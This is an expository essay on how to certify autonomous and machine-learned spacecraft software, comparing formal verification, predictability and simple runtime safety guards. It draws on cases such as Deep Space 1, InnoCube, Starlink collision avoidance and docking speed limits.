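Suppose a loop reads the first *n* entries in a list of 20 sensor readings. The entry number *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1, and a read is safe only if *i* is at most 19, so the prover has to show that *n* is never more than 20. If nothing in the program ensures this, the proof fails, and the engineers have found either a bug or an assumption they forgot to write down.

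Denney and Fischer's software generated an attitude estimator based on Deep Space 1's requirements. The estimator combined gyroscope and star tracker readings to work out which way the spacecraft was pointing. Along with the program, the software generated the statements needed to prove four properties: that the program never read outside a list, gave every variable a value before using it, kept certain tables of numbers symmetric and used every sensor reading.

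For most of these properties, the extra statements added 5 to 10% to the size of the code. The tool produced up to 865 conditions per property. For two of the properties, the prover dealt with every condition, taking about a second each on average. For the property about sensor readings, the prover could not prove one condition because the rule was stricter than necessary. An engineer would have to examine that condition by hand.

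Reviewers need to trust only the definitions of the four properties, the tool that produces the conditions and the proof checker. The code generator and the theorem prover are large programs that may contain bugs, but the separate proof checker can catch their mistakes. Denney and Fischer kept the condition-producing tool simple enough for people to check by reading it. Somebody still has to understand this tool completely, but it is small and runs on the ground.

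The proofs cover the source code, and the compiler could still introduce an error when translating it into machine instructions. The proofs also cover only the four stated properties. An estimator that mixed up two axes could satisfy them all and still give the wrong direction.

### Bounding a neural network

For a neural network, engineers can use the method from the ECSS handbook, which calculates limits on the outputs for a whole range of inputs. For example, a tiny network might take as its input a pointing error *e* between −1 and 1 degrees. One unit outputs *e* when *e* is positive and zero otherwise. A second unit outputs −*e* when *e* is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to get a thruster command, which must never exceed 1.5.

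Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts the sum between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. But the network is safe. The two units can never both output 1, because *e* cannot be positive and negative at the same time, and the true maximum is 1. The tool recovers the proof by splitting the range of *e* in two. The first unit outputs zero when *e* is between −1 and 0, and the second outputs zero when *e* is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1 in each half and therefore over the whole range.

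Practical tools calculate tighter bounds, but many work the same way, splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

A network is harder to verify when it controls a spacecraft than on its own, because each command changes the spacecraft's motion and therefore the network's next input. The tool has to follow every possible motion step by step, and any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step. Extra variables make this much worse. If a tool divides each variable's range into ten parts, four variables give 10,000 cells and 12 give a trillion.

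Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, note that industry widely uses sampling because it can handle larger systems, even though it cannot give a formal guarantee. They also describe a method of proof in which engineers look for a quantity, like energy, that always falls while the network is in control. Such a quantity can show that the system settles down but is often hard to find.

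An annual competition is a good guide to what verification tools can do. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of running four tools on 12 systems controlled by neural networks, including two spacecraft examples. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests six tools on versions of the same examples in which time advances in fixed steps. The table shows the competition results for one tool, CORA, and the fixed-step results for all six.

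| | Attitude control | Docking in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Variables describing the motion | 6 | 4 |
| Network | 3 hidden layers of 64 units | 2 hidden layers of 256 units |
| Adjustable numbers in the network | About 9,000 | About 68,000 |
| Starting conditions | Each variable within a range of 0.01 | Anywhere in a square 36 metres across, at up to 0.28 metres per second along each axis |
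| Requirement | Stay out of one unsafe region | Stay under a speed limit that gets stricter as the spacecraft approaches its target |
| Period covered | 3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| CORA in the competition | Proof in 5.2 seconds | No answer after 95 seconds |
| Six tools on the fixed-step version | Three found a proof, the fastest in 2.4 seconds | None found a proof, and two did not support this type of network |

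The docking example has fewer variables, so the number of variables cannot be the whole explanation. CORA also took only 33 seconds to verify a drone with 12 variables over a five-second period. The docking network is larger, its starting region is far wider and the proof has to cover a longer period. Sasaki and colleagues report that the simulated dockings looked stable, but CORA's bounds on the spacecraft's position grew until they were useless. A failed proof like this does not mean the controller is unsafe.

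Some docking networks can be verified. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), researchers in an Air Force Research Laboratory programme worked with Stanford to prove that a spacecraft using a different two-dimensional docking network would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region, and would never dock too fast. According to the same paper, current methods are limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion.

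Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, go further and call formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control, because it can handle only small problems over short periods. They prefer to test the controller in a loop with increasingly realistic simulators and hardware. They report that neural network controllers of this kind usually have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units, which is often small enough to analyse. Time seems to be the greater obstacle, since a proof that covers three seconds is of limited use on a spacecraft like Deep Space 1, whose turns could take over an hour.

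The competition also provides some of the best evidence for designing software to be verifiable. In another example, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Its designers trained two networks of the same size, one in the usual way and one on whole ranges of inputs to reduce the effect of small uncertainties. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. A standard that required proof would give developers a reason to train networks the second way, even if the resulting controller used slightly more fuel.

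### When the specification is wrong

All these methods check software against a written specification. If the specification is wrong, the spacecraft can still fail even when the proof is correct. Critics therefore argue that validation deserves more attention than verification, especially for systems that adapt.

In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) want a single spacecraft to explore a world that no spacecraft has visited and change its behaviour as it learns. They agree that engineering from fixed requirements is rigorous and verifiable. But this approach assumes that engineers can specify the behaviour in advance, and Ono, Selva and colleagues think too little is known about such a world to do that.

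One of their examples is OSIRIS-REx, a NASA mission to the asteroid Bennu. Engineers had planned to guide the touchdown with a laser ranging system, but the surface turned out to be so rocky that they considered this too risky and switched to an experimental method that used camera images. A proof that the laser guidance met its original requirements would still have been valid, but it would not have made the touchdown safe.

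Even familiar tasks can be hard to specify for learned models. Engineers might prove that small changes in brightness never alter the label a network gives to a patch of ground, but they cannot prove that it recognises all soft sand, because nobody can define soft sand in terms of a million brightness values. ESA is working with KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space on guidelines for verifying and validating learned models. The same difficulty arises in one of the project's three trial cases, navigation from camera images.

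Validation has an advantage here, because experts who watch a simulated mission may notice a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody thought to forbid, whereas a proof covers only the rules that someone has specified.

Supporters of verifiability can reply that writing requirements precisely is one of the best ways to find errors in them. Brat's 2021 talk *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes a NASA tool called FRET, which turns structured English into formal logic. It can then check whether any program could satisfy all the requirements, whatever the environment does. Suppose one requirement is to keep the camera on an asteroid throughout the approach, and another is to turn the radiator away from the Sun within 50 seconds of overheating. If the two can require different orientations at the same time, no program can satisfy both, and engineers can learn this before they write any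 code. At the time of the talk, FRET could not handle requirements about probabilities, such as labelling 99% of sand correctly, which learned models usually need.

They can also reply that engineers do not have to specify everything. Engineers can easily specify that the battery must not fall below a certain charge, even though nobody can say in advance which rock on an unexplored moon will be the most interesting. The Air Force programme listed such limits for spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft: keep a safe distance, do not point sensitive sensors at the Sun, and do not let components overheat. A standard could require proof that the software respects these limits and leave its choice of rock to be checked by validation.

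Engineers can use automatic proofs even on software that adapts, because they can repeat the proofs after every change. At about a second each, 865 proofs take less than 15 minutes, while a new round of realistic tests can take weeks. This works only if the change leaves the stated properties and the model of the spacecraft intact. The new version must also pass the checks before it takes control, which rules out a network that keeps learning while it flies the spacecraft.

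These replies are convincing for limits that engineers can state in advance, but much less convincing for goals. Even the limits rest on assumptions about the destination, as Bennu's rocks showed. A standard that puts verifiability first should therefore require suppliers to list the assumptions behind each proof, in terms that operators can check against what the spacecraft finds. For example, if a proof of safe landing assumes that no rock is taller than 20 centimetres, the first close-up pictures may show that the proof does not apply.

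## The case for putting predictability first

Most people who depend on a spacecraft never read its code or the proofs about it, so they rely on their own expectations of what it will do. Operators book a ground antenna for the hour when they expect the spacecraft to point at Earth. Astronauts watching a cargo ship approach their station have to judge whether each thruster firing is normal. The owner of a nearby satellite decides whether to move it based on where they expect the spacecraft to be tomorrow. If these people expect the wrong thing, they can make a dangerous decision even when the software meets its specification.

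Those who put predictability first care more about foreseeable behaviour than about readable code. They would accept a neural network that nobody fully understands if people had forecast its behaviour within stated bounds and the spacecraft had stayed inside them, but would reject a short, proven program that kept surprising the people who work with it.

### Four kinds of predictability

People mean at least four things when they call a spacecraft predictable:

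| Kind | What people can foresee | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input and internal state give the same output | Replay recorded inputs and compare the outputs |
| Bounded timing | The output arrives before a deadline | Calculate or measure the longest running time |
| Bounded behaviour under disturbance | The spacecraft stays within limits when sensors, hardware or surroundings misbehave | Vary the conditions in simulation, test real hardware, or prove a bound |
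| Anticipation by outsiders | People who did not build the system know roughly what it will do next | Ask them for forecasts and compare these with what happens |

A frozen neural network is often deterministic, and its running time barely changes because it performs the same number of multiplications for every input. A planner that searches for a route may take far longer on one map than on another, even though people wrote all its rules.

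Bounded behaviour and outsiders' ability to anticipate what the software will do matter more in practice than determinism, because determinism does not help with new inputs and a spacecraft almost never receives exactly the same input twice. These two properties are also harder to establish, since they depend on the hardware and on other people as well as on the program.

### A learned controller that avoids the Sun

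Hobbs and colleagues prefer a test campaign to formal proof, and the campaign ended with a flight on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite measuring about 10 by 20 by 30 centimetres. The team, mostly from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit US research organisation, used a neural network to point the satellite. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It issued a series of orientations, and the satellite's ordinary control system turned the satellite to each one.

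The two requirements can conflict. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, a sensor turned 30 degrees off target, directly away from the Sun, is still within 45 degrees of the Sun. In flight, the Sun drifted towards the target direction and the network turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target, but it never pointed too close to the Sun. An operator who knows the Sun's path and knows that Sun avoidance takes priority can foresee this kind of behaviour without understanding any of the numbers in the network.

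Before the flight, the team worked through increasingly realistic tests:

| Test | Number of runs | What was real |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with textbook physics | Thousands | Nothing |
| Processor in the loop | 10 | The spacecraft processor |
| Hardware in the loop | 8 | The processor, a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, and reaction wheels |

They also ran a more detailed simulation of the satellite before testing the network on the processor. In all these tests, the network steered the simulated satellite. Engineers often test flight processors with recorded data instead, which cannot show the combined effect of a series of decisions.

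The processor tests showed that commands were coming too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team made them less frequent. The tests also revealed an error in the calculation of the commanded orientations. A reviewer might have found that error by reading the code, but the settling problem came from how the network and the satellite interacted.

The ground results closely matched the flight. The satellite's orientation usually differed from the simulated one by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while it was settling after big turns. However, the team ran these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state, which nobody could have known precisely days in advance. The match is good evidence that the simulators represent the satellite well, but operators could not have used these results as a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues accept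 this, and value tests before a flight mainly for the trends and bounds they provide.

A standard could require engineers to forecast the result of the manoeuvre. They would simulate it from a few thousand plausible starting states, record the range that contains 95% of the results, and check after the flight whether the satellite stayed inside it. The width of the range would also matter, because operators can plan around an uncertainty of 5 degrees, but a range of 90 degrees is nearly useless.

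The number of realistic tests was also small. Even if all eight hardware runs were independent and went perfectly, they would exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates *p* above about 31% (the solution of (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05). The thousands of simple simulations could support a much lower failure rate, but only if the simulator is accurate. Eight hardware runs are a reasonable check for a simulator error that appears every time, but they would probably miss one that appears once in a hundred runs.

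### The Würzburg test

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned model that directly commanded a satellite's reaction wheels, which turn the satellite one way by speeding up the other way. The team, based at the University of Würzburg, trained the network entirely in simulation and first used it in orbit on 30 October 2025, aboard the 4.2-kilogram satellite InnoCube. The team considers it the first learned model to control a spacecraft's orientation in orbit. The model took about 38 milliseconds to calculate each command and had one second to do so.

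In one session that December, the satellite made the same turn six times. In simulation, it took 36 to 38 seconds to settle within one degree of the goal on every axis. In orbit, it took 92, 66, 44, 96, 74 and 44 seconds. Operators could have predicted the satellite's final orientation, but not when it would settle there. If a radio contact had begun 60 seconds into each turn, the satellite would still have been settling in four of the six.

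Some of the delay came from the wheels. After being switched on, a wheel could ignore commands for up to 20 seconds, and at low speeds it sometimes stopped responding. The speed readings occasionally jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute while the wheel was behaving normally. The training simulation included none of these faults, but the network still brought the satellite within a degree of its goal on all 13 turns in the two main sessions. This is better evidence of bounded behaviour than a test with planned disturbances, because nobody had prepared the network for these faults. But 13 turns on one satellite is a small sample. InnoCube also had no precise outside reference such as a star tracker, so the team calculated the angles by adding up gyroscope readings, which can drift.

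InnoCube's ordinary controller is a short formula that an engineer could understand in minutes. It settled within one degree on only five of 13 comparable turns, and within two degrees on all 13. The comparison is unfair, as Djebko and colleagues acknowledge, because the satellite's original mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. Still, an engineer who fully understood the formula would not have known from it alone how accurately the satellite would point.

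### When two satellites both move

Collision avoidance is where outsiders most need to anticipate what a spacecraft will do. A US Space Force squadron compares the predicted paths of satellites and debris every eight hours and warns operators of close approaches. Most operators act if the probability of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. This process works reasonably well for debris, which cannot maneuver.

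Suppose instead that two satellites are on course to collide, and the software on each plans its manoeuvre separately. Both programs are designed on the assumption that the other satellite will hold its course. Each raises its own satellite by 500 metres, so the satellites collide 500 metres higher up. This could happen even if both programs were simple and deterministic, and engineers had correctly proved that each one leaves a gap of 500 metres when the other satellite holds its course.

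In the joint NASA and SpaceX paper *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, Hejduk, Miller and colleagues consider this problem unsolvable for two autonomous fleets that replan at short notice and cannot exchange plans quickly. They compare it to the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, since Cosmos 2251 had stopped working years earlier and could not manoeuvre.

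The satellites in SpaceX's Starlink constellation recalculate their paths about every ten minutes. They can change a routine manoeuvre until 12 hours beforehand, and a collision-avoidance manoeuvre even later. But *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) advises operators to allow 16 hours for sharing a plan through the checks that run every eight hours, in case the plan misses one round. A satellite can therefore change its plan before the operators of nearby satellites have received the previous one.

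NASA and SpaceX avoid collisions between their satellites by making one side predictable. NASA announces its satellites' manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the plan, while SpaceX's satellites make any manoeuvres needed to avoid a collision. Hejduk and colleagues report that this works well. It would not work between two operators that both want to replan within hours.

Many operators do not share their plans. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, an announcement of the company's tracking service, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite in late 2025. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, cutting the predicted distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of the change being detected. SpaceX suggests that waiting for human approval might have taken too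 long. The company was promoting its own service, but the example shows why predictability cannot simply mean keeping people in charge of every manoeuvre.

A SpaceX vice-president cited in UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches* said that no global treaty or standard requires operators to share planned paths. Over a few months, Starlink satellites avoided about 650 active satellites run by others, and only about half of those had operators who shared their plans with SpaceX.

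Other operators need to know a satellite's planned path, not only the rule that triggers its manoeuvres. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in six months, more than 1,100 a day, and SpaceX has disclosed that they move when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) points out that such a probability is an estimate that depends on tracking quality and on assumptions about the objects' sizes, and argues that crossing a threshold should not by itself authorise a manoeuvre. Because the estimate depends on tracking, another operator with different data may calculate a probability below the threshold and wrongly conclude that the Starlink satellite will stay put.

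### The Starling experiment

NASA's Starling mission gave engineers a chance to test coordination between two autonomous fleets. Its four small satellites flew close to Starlink's orbits and also planned their own manoeuvres. NASA and SpaceX designed a shared service that works as follows:

1. An operator submits a planned path. The service checks it against the other operators' paths and returns any warnings, ideally in under a minute.
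2. Each risky approach appears on a shared board marked "none", which means that neither operator has taken a position.
3. An operator who marks it "claimed" promises to move and submits a new path. The other operator should then hold course.
4. An operator who marks it "refused" will not move, perhaps because the satellite has no thrusters or too little time. The other operator then knows to act.

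A satellite that definitely won't move is easier to avoid than one that might, so a refusal to move can be helpful even though it may sound uncooperative. For the same reason, a broken satellite can be easier to avoid than a very capable one whose plans are secret.

The designers considered and rejected fixed right-of-way rules enforced by a central authority. Newman and Hejduk explain that a rule that suits one pair of fleets may not suit another, and that countries are unlikely to accept a single authority. The service instead keeps a record of who claimed what, and regulators can audit it. The weakness is that nobody has to claim anything. If one operator must commit 24 hours before an approach and the other only 12, the second can wait until the first has to move.

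In the test NASA describes, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. This shows that the procedure can work between two cooperating operators, but it is weak evidence about how it would work among dozens, some of them competitors who would each prefer that another operator use its fuel.

### Chains of manoeuvres

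A large fleet of satellites may be unpredictable even if each satellite is predictable. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a satellite that avoids debris can move closer to a neighbour in its own constellation. The neighbour then moves away, which brings it closer to the next satellite, and so on.

Whether the chain dies out depends on how strongly each satellite responds to the one before. Suppose the first satellite shifts by 200 metres, and each later one shifts 10% further than the one before. The 22nd satellite after the first then shifts by 200 × 1.1²², or about 1,600 metres. If each shifts 10% less instead, that satellite shifts by about 20 metres.

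Chen and colleagues found what looked like a chain of 22 steps after a NASA satellite approached a Starlink satellite in June 2023. In another case, they counted 27 extra manoeuvres after a piece of debris came close. They inferred the chains from tracking data rather than from SpaceX's records of why each satellite moved, so some of the links may be coincidences. If they are right, weaker responses would dampen these chains but let the gaps between satellites shrink, so the constellation would need wider spacing and could hold fewer satellites. They propose that each satellite respond to its neighbours on both sides instead.

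Testing satellites one at a time would not show whether a disturbance to one satellite shrinks as it spreads to others. A certification standard would therefore also need to require operators of large constellations to show that it does.

### Surprises on unexplored worlds

One objection to putting predictability first is that autonomy is most valuable in situations nobody foresaw. If operators knew everything a spacecraft would do, they could send it a list of commands. Ono and colleagues point out that even Mars keeps surprising engineers. The InSight lander's heat probe could not dig to its planned depth in the unusual soil, and the first rock that the Perseverance rover tried to sample crumbled to powder. A journey to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so scientists cannot easily send a better-prepared spacecraft after each surprise. A spacecraft there would have to form and test hypotheses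 itself.

Supporters of predictability can reply, much as supporters of verifiability do, that limits on a spacecraft's behaviour matter more than its individual choices. Operators can expect a spacecraft at Neptune's moon Triton to stay above a certain altitude, keep a fifth of its fuel in reserve and contact Earth on schedule, whichever geyser it photographs. How precise predictions must be also depends on who a surprise could harm, so a satellite with thousands of Starlink neighbours needs more precise predictions than a spacecraft alone at Neptune.

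This reply works less well for a fast flyby. Limits that engineers write before launch may forbid the best observation, such as a low pass through a geyser's plume. An orbiter can wait while people on Earth study its pictures and relax the limit. From Neptune, a signal takes about eight hours to reach Earth and return, and by then a flyby may be over. A standard that put predictability first would sometimes prevent good science this way. That loss may be acceptable when the alternative is risking the only spacecraft that will visit in a generation, but scientists could reasonably disagree.

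### Learning after launch

Another objection is that forecasts go out of date when the software learns. Hobbs and colleagues expect learned models in space to develop in roughly three phases. At present, engineers train the model on the ground and freeze it before use. Next, they may keep training it on the ground with new data and periodically send up new versions. Eventually, the model may train on board.

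The Würzburg team has already replaced a network after launch. Between InnoCube's launch and the first test, operators tightened the safety limits and capped the satellite's rotation at 20 degrees per second. The team flew the original network with these limits imposed from outside the network, then trained it further on the ground to stay within them and uploaded the new version. InnoCube can store several networks, and operators choose between them by command, so they can go back to an old one if a new one behaves strangely.

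A reviewer can often see which few lines a patch changes in ordinary software, but retraining can alter every number in a neural network, so the whole network needs testing again. The retrained network can pass the same tests as the old one and still be unpredictable to operators. Suppose both pass 10,000 simulated manoeuvres, but in 300 of them the new one turns the satellite the opposite way round. Both are safe, yet operators who know the old network would be surprised 3% of the time. It also takes operators about two years to learn how one spacecraft behaves, and frequent updates could keep them from ever finishing. A standard could therefore require suppliers to compare each new version with the last and tell operators where the behaviour differs.

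These measures are feasible as long as the network stays frozen between updates. If it trains on board, it may act on what it has learned before anyone on the ground tests the new version. Hobbs and colleagues offer no test procedure for this phase and expect safety to depend heavily on separate mechanisms that monitor the network and limit its actions. Operators could then predict only that the spacecraft will stay within those limits, and only if the mechanisms that enforce them do not change as the network learns.

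## The case for a simple guard around complex software

People who hold the fourth view would require only the runtime guard, the small program that blocks dangerous commands, to be simple, verifiable and predictable. The software behind the guard could be a large neural network that nobody understands, or even one that keeps learning after launch, as long as it cannot get a harmful command past the guard.

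A simple guard could save a great deal of work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the guarded software grows, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when that software changes. The guard's task is also easier, because it only has to keep the vehicle safe, regardless of how well the mission is going.

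Their main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards a human pilot. In May 2016, a student in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers could verify that one manoeuvre and the rule that triggers it, even though nobody can verify a pilot.

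Europe's ATV, an automated cargo ship for the International Space Station, carried a guard too. According to ESA's *ATV Jules Verne docked to the ISS*, a separate computer constantly compared the ship's position and the main computer's performance with stored data. If it detected danger, it would cut off the normal control system, command an avoidance manoeuvre, and then turn the ship toward the Sun so that the solar panels delivered full power. The guard was the only computer on board that ran category A software.

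### Switching to a backup

A guard has to look ahead. A spacecraft that is 10 metres from a station and closing at 5 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. So the guard must keep the spacecraft in states from which it can still recover. A switching guard, which engineers also call a Simplex architecture, does this by repeating four steps:

1. Read the spacecraft's position and speed, and the command that the complex software wants to give.
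2. Predict where that command would leave the spacecraft a moment later.
3. Simulate a backup manoeuvre from there, and check that it reaches a safe place without breaking any limit on the way.
4. If it does, pass the command on. If it does not, discard the command and start the backup manoeuvre now.

If the spacecraft begins in a recoverable state, it will still be in one after every round, whatever the complex software commands. This argument requires no knowledge of what is inside that software, so it applies equally to a ten-line formula and a huge network. However, it depends on an accurate model of how the spacecraft moves.

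Engineers can also calculate all the recoverable states before launch, which leaves less computing to do on board, but this becomes impractical when there are many variables. Simulating the manoeuvre on board works better for complicated systems, but the prediction gets less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

The safe place has to remain safe for as long as the spacecraft is there. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a spacecraft near another one usually cannot stop, because their orbits differ slightly and they drift relative to each other. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use a simplified model of orbital motion to describe two solutions. The spacecraft can wait on the same orbit as its target, some distance ahead or behind, or it can fly a closed loop around the target without using its thrusters.

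Near the limit, a guard may switch between the two controllers many times in a short period, which can wear out the thrusters. Some guards therefore keep the backup in control until a release condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or an operator's approval.

### A speed limit for docking

Suppose a 50-kilogram spacecraft with half a newton of thrust approaches a station in a straight line. It can brake at 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01 metres per second squared. From speed *v*, it needs *v*² ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 50*v*² metres to stop. With 50 metres to go, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1 metre per second. (A real docking guard would also permit gentle contact at the end.)

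This limit assumes that the guard has perfect information and acts instantly. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists what the clearance must cover besides braking: errors in the estimated position, movement while the computer senses and calculates, and errors in following the planned path. With a ten-second delay, the spacecraft travels 10*v* metres before it starts to brake, so the limit is the speed at which 50*v*² + 10*v* = 50.

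Thrusters may also be unavailable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) simulates a spacecraft whose thrusters fire for 60 seconds and must then cool for 300. The table adds that cooling time and some other complications to the docking example.

| Situation at 50 metres | Condition at the limit | Speed limit (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts at once | 50*v*² = 50 | 1.00 |
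| Ten-second delay | 50*v*² + 10*v* = 50 | 0.90 |
| Ten-second delay, and the distance reading may be 5 metres too long | 50*v*² + 10*v* = 45 | 0.85 |
| Ten-second delay, during which the complex software accelerates towards the station at 0.01 metres per second squared | 50(*v* + 0.1)² + 10*v* + 0.5 = 50 | 0.81 |
| Thrusters must cool for 300 seconds first | 50*v*² + 300*v* = 50 | 0.16 |

A guard that assumed braking starts instantly would allow 1 metre per second in every row. With the ten-second delay, the spacecraft would coast 10 metres, brake over the remaining 40 and hit the station at about 0.45 metres per second.

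### Changing the command as little as possible

A filtering guard adjusts the command instead of replacing it. Engineers first choose a safety function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the spacecraft. It must be zero or more in every state the guard treats as safe, and negative elsewhere. If the complex software wants the command *u*₀, the guard solves this problem:

minimise |*u* − *u*₀|², subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

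Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero, so the spacecraft never leaves the safe region. The guard changes the original command as little as it can while meeting this condition.

For the docking spacecraft with instant braking, a suitable function is *h* = 0.02*d* − *v*², where *d* is the distance to the station. Let *u* be the acceleration towards the station. Since *d* shrinks at rate *v* and *v* grows at rate *u*, d*h*/d*t* = −2*v*(0.01 + *u*). If engineers choose α(*h*) = 0.05*h*, the condition becomes

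*u* ≤ 0.05*h*/(2*v*) − 0.01

Suppose the complex software asks for full acceleration towards the station, 0.01 metres per second squared, when the spacecraft is 50 metres away:

| Speed (metres per second) | *h* | Largest *u* allowed | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0275 | Passes the command unchanged |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.0013 | Cuts the acceleration to about an eighth |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −0.0047 | Brakes at about half strength |
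| 1.0 | 0 | −0.01 | Brakes at full strength |

A switching guard would have allowed full acceleration until the spacecraft was almost at the limit, and then braked as hard as possible. A larger α makes the filter more like a switching guard, because it intervenes later and more abruptly.

Engineers must also prove that some permitted command always exists. In this example, full braking keeps *h* constant, so it satisfies the condition anywhere in the safe region. The obvious choice, *h* = *d*, would not work because thrust changes the distance only by first changing the speed. The condition would therefore not contain *u*, and the guard would have nothing to adjust.

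Filters can enforce several limits at once, but only if they have access to the right commands. The CubeSat network that avoided the Sun issued only orientation commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a filter acting on these commands cannot directly limit the torque on the satellite and tends to intervene more often than necessary.

### A lunar lander's distance estimate

The European machine learning handbook calls a guard a "safety cage". In one of its examples, a learned model estimates a lander's distance from the Moon's surface, and that estimate determines when the engines fire to slow the lander. If they fire too late, the lander crashes, whereas firing too early wastes fuel and lengthens the descent, which the lander can survive if it has fuel to spare.

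The handbook suggests running a classical algorithm, without machine learning, in parallel with the learned model to prevent a crash. The classical estimate is probably less precise, but the two should be fairly close. Another program checks whether the incoming data resemble the model's training data. If the estimates disagree, a gate uses that check to choose between them. The handbook also suggests giving the classical algorithm more weight as the lander nears the surface. Extra laser sensors or a camera would help with faults in the measurements themselves.

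Suppose the classical estimate is always within 100 metres of the truth, and the gate accepts the learned estimate only if the two estimates differ by at most 100 metres. If the classical algorithm gives 700 metres, the gate rejects a learned estimate of 900 and accepts one of 790. The true distance could be as low as 600 metres, so the accepted estimate could be wrong by 190. The worst-case error is 200 metres, twice that of the classical algorithm alone.

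The learned model makes the lander more accurate on most descents but weakens the guarantee. Designers could preserve the guarantee by using the classical estimate to set the latest moment for braking and the learned one for finer adjustments before then. With a classical estimate of 700 metres, the lander would have to brake in time for a surface 600 metres away, regardless of the learned model's estimate.

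The handbook describes a similar guard for a spacecraft approaching another in orbit. A Kalman filter, a standard method that combines predicted motion with measurements, calculates a range for the distance between the two. If the learned model's estimate is outside that range, the approaching spacecraft switches to its other sensors or moves away.

### Whether machine learning may do the guarding

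The handbook recommends a classical algorithm over a second learned model, advising, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." A second learned model can fail in new ways and may also fail for the same reason as the first. For example, if two networks are trained only on pictures of a sunlit surface, long shadows could cause errors in both.

The Aerospace Corporation's team was more willing to use a statistical model. Hobbs and colleagues describe a watchdog called BetterNet, which they fitted to simulations of their CubeSat. It reads the values inside the neural network as the network runs, and estimates the probability that the satellite will meet both of its pointing requirements. It also scores how unusual the situation is compared with the simulations.

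In a later test on data from the flight, the performance that the watchdog predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds. The sensor strayed too far from its target at about 1,250 seconds, so the watchdog gave nearly six minutes' warning. The score for unusual situations stayed low, which suggests that the simulations had prepared the watchdog for this case.

This result is promising, but it comes from a single event that was fairly easy to foresee. The satellite missed its target because it was avoiding the Sun, whose path engineers can calculate years ahead. A simple geometric calculation might have given the same warning. The watchdog would be more impressive if it gave early warning of a fault that nobody had simulated, such as a sticking reaction wheel. One flight is also not enough to show how often it would raise false alarms.

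The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in the team's design the watchdog only predicts trouble and separate guards enforce the limits. A learned watchdog could also be allowed to switch to the backup early, but never to overrule the guard. The guard would still work if the watchdog missed a problem, and a false alarm would delay the mission but usually not make it less safe.

Learned software can even help plan the escape. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe guards in which a neural network proposes backup manoeuvres and an ordinary program checks each one. If the network proposes something unsafe, or nothing, the spacecraft follows the last manoeuvre that passed. The handbook's warning makes most sense as a rule about which software approves commands. A learned model can safely suggest manoeuvres if a verifiable program must approve each one before the spacecraft follows it.

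### Glass Box

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a guard for CubeSats that run machine learning on board. They are concerned about the long periods without contact, which they put at 86 minutes of each 96-minute orbit. Every command from the learned model would have to pass six checks:

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Power | At least 0.5 watts to spare |
| Temperature | Between −20 and 70 °C |
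| Collision | Probability below 1 in 10,000 |
| Battery | More than 20% charged |
| Radiation | Expected rate of memory errors below a threshold |
| Confidence | The learned model's own uncertainty below a threshold |

If a command passes all six conditions, the guard approves it. For a minor violation, the guard substitutes a safe default and asks to notify the ground. For a serious one, it blocks the command and may trigger safe mode. Seven further rules cover behaviour over time, including one that keeps the satellite in safe mode until recovery is confirmed. Barma and colleagues used two automated tools to check that the seven rules fit with the six conditions.

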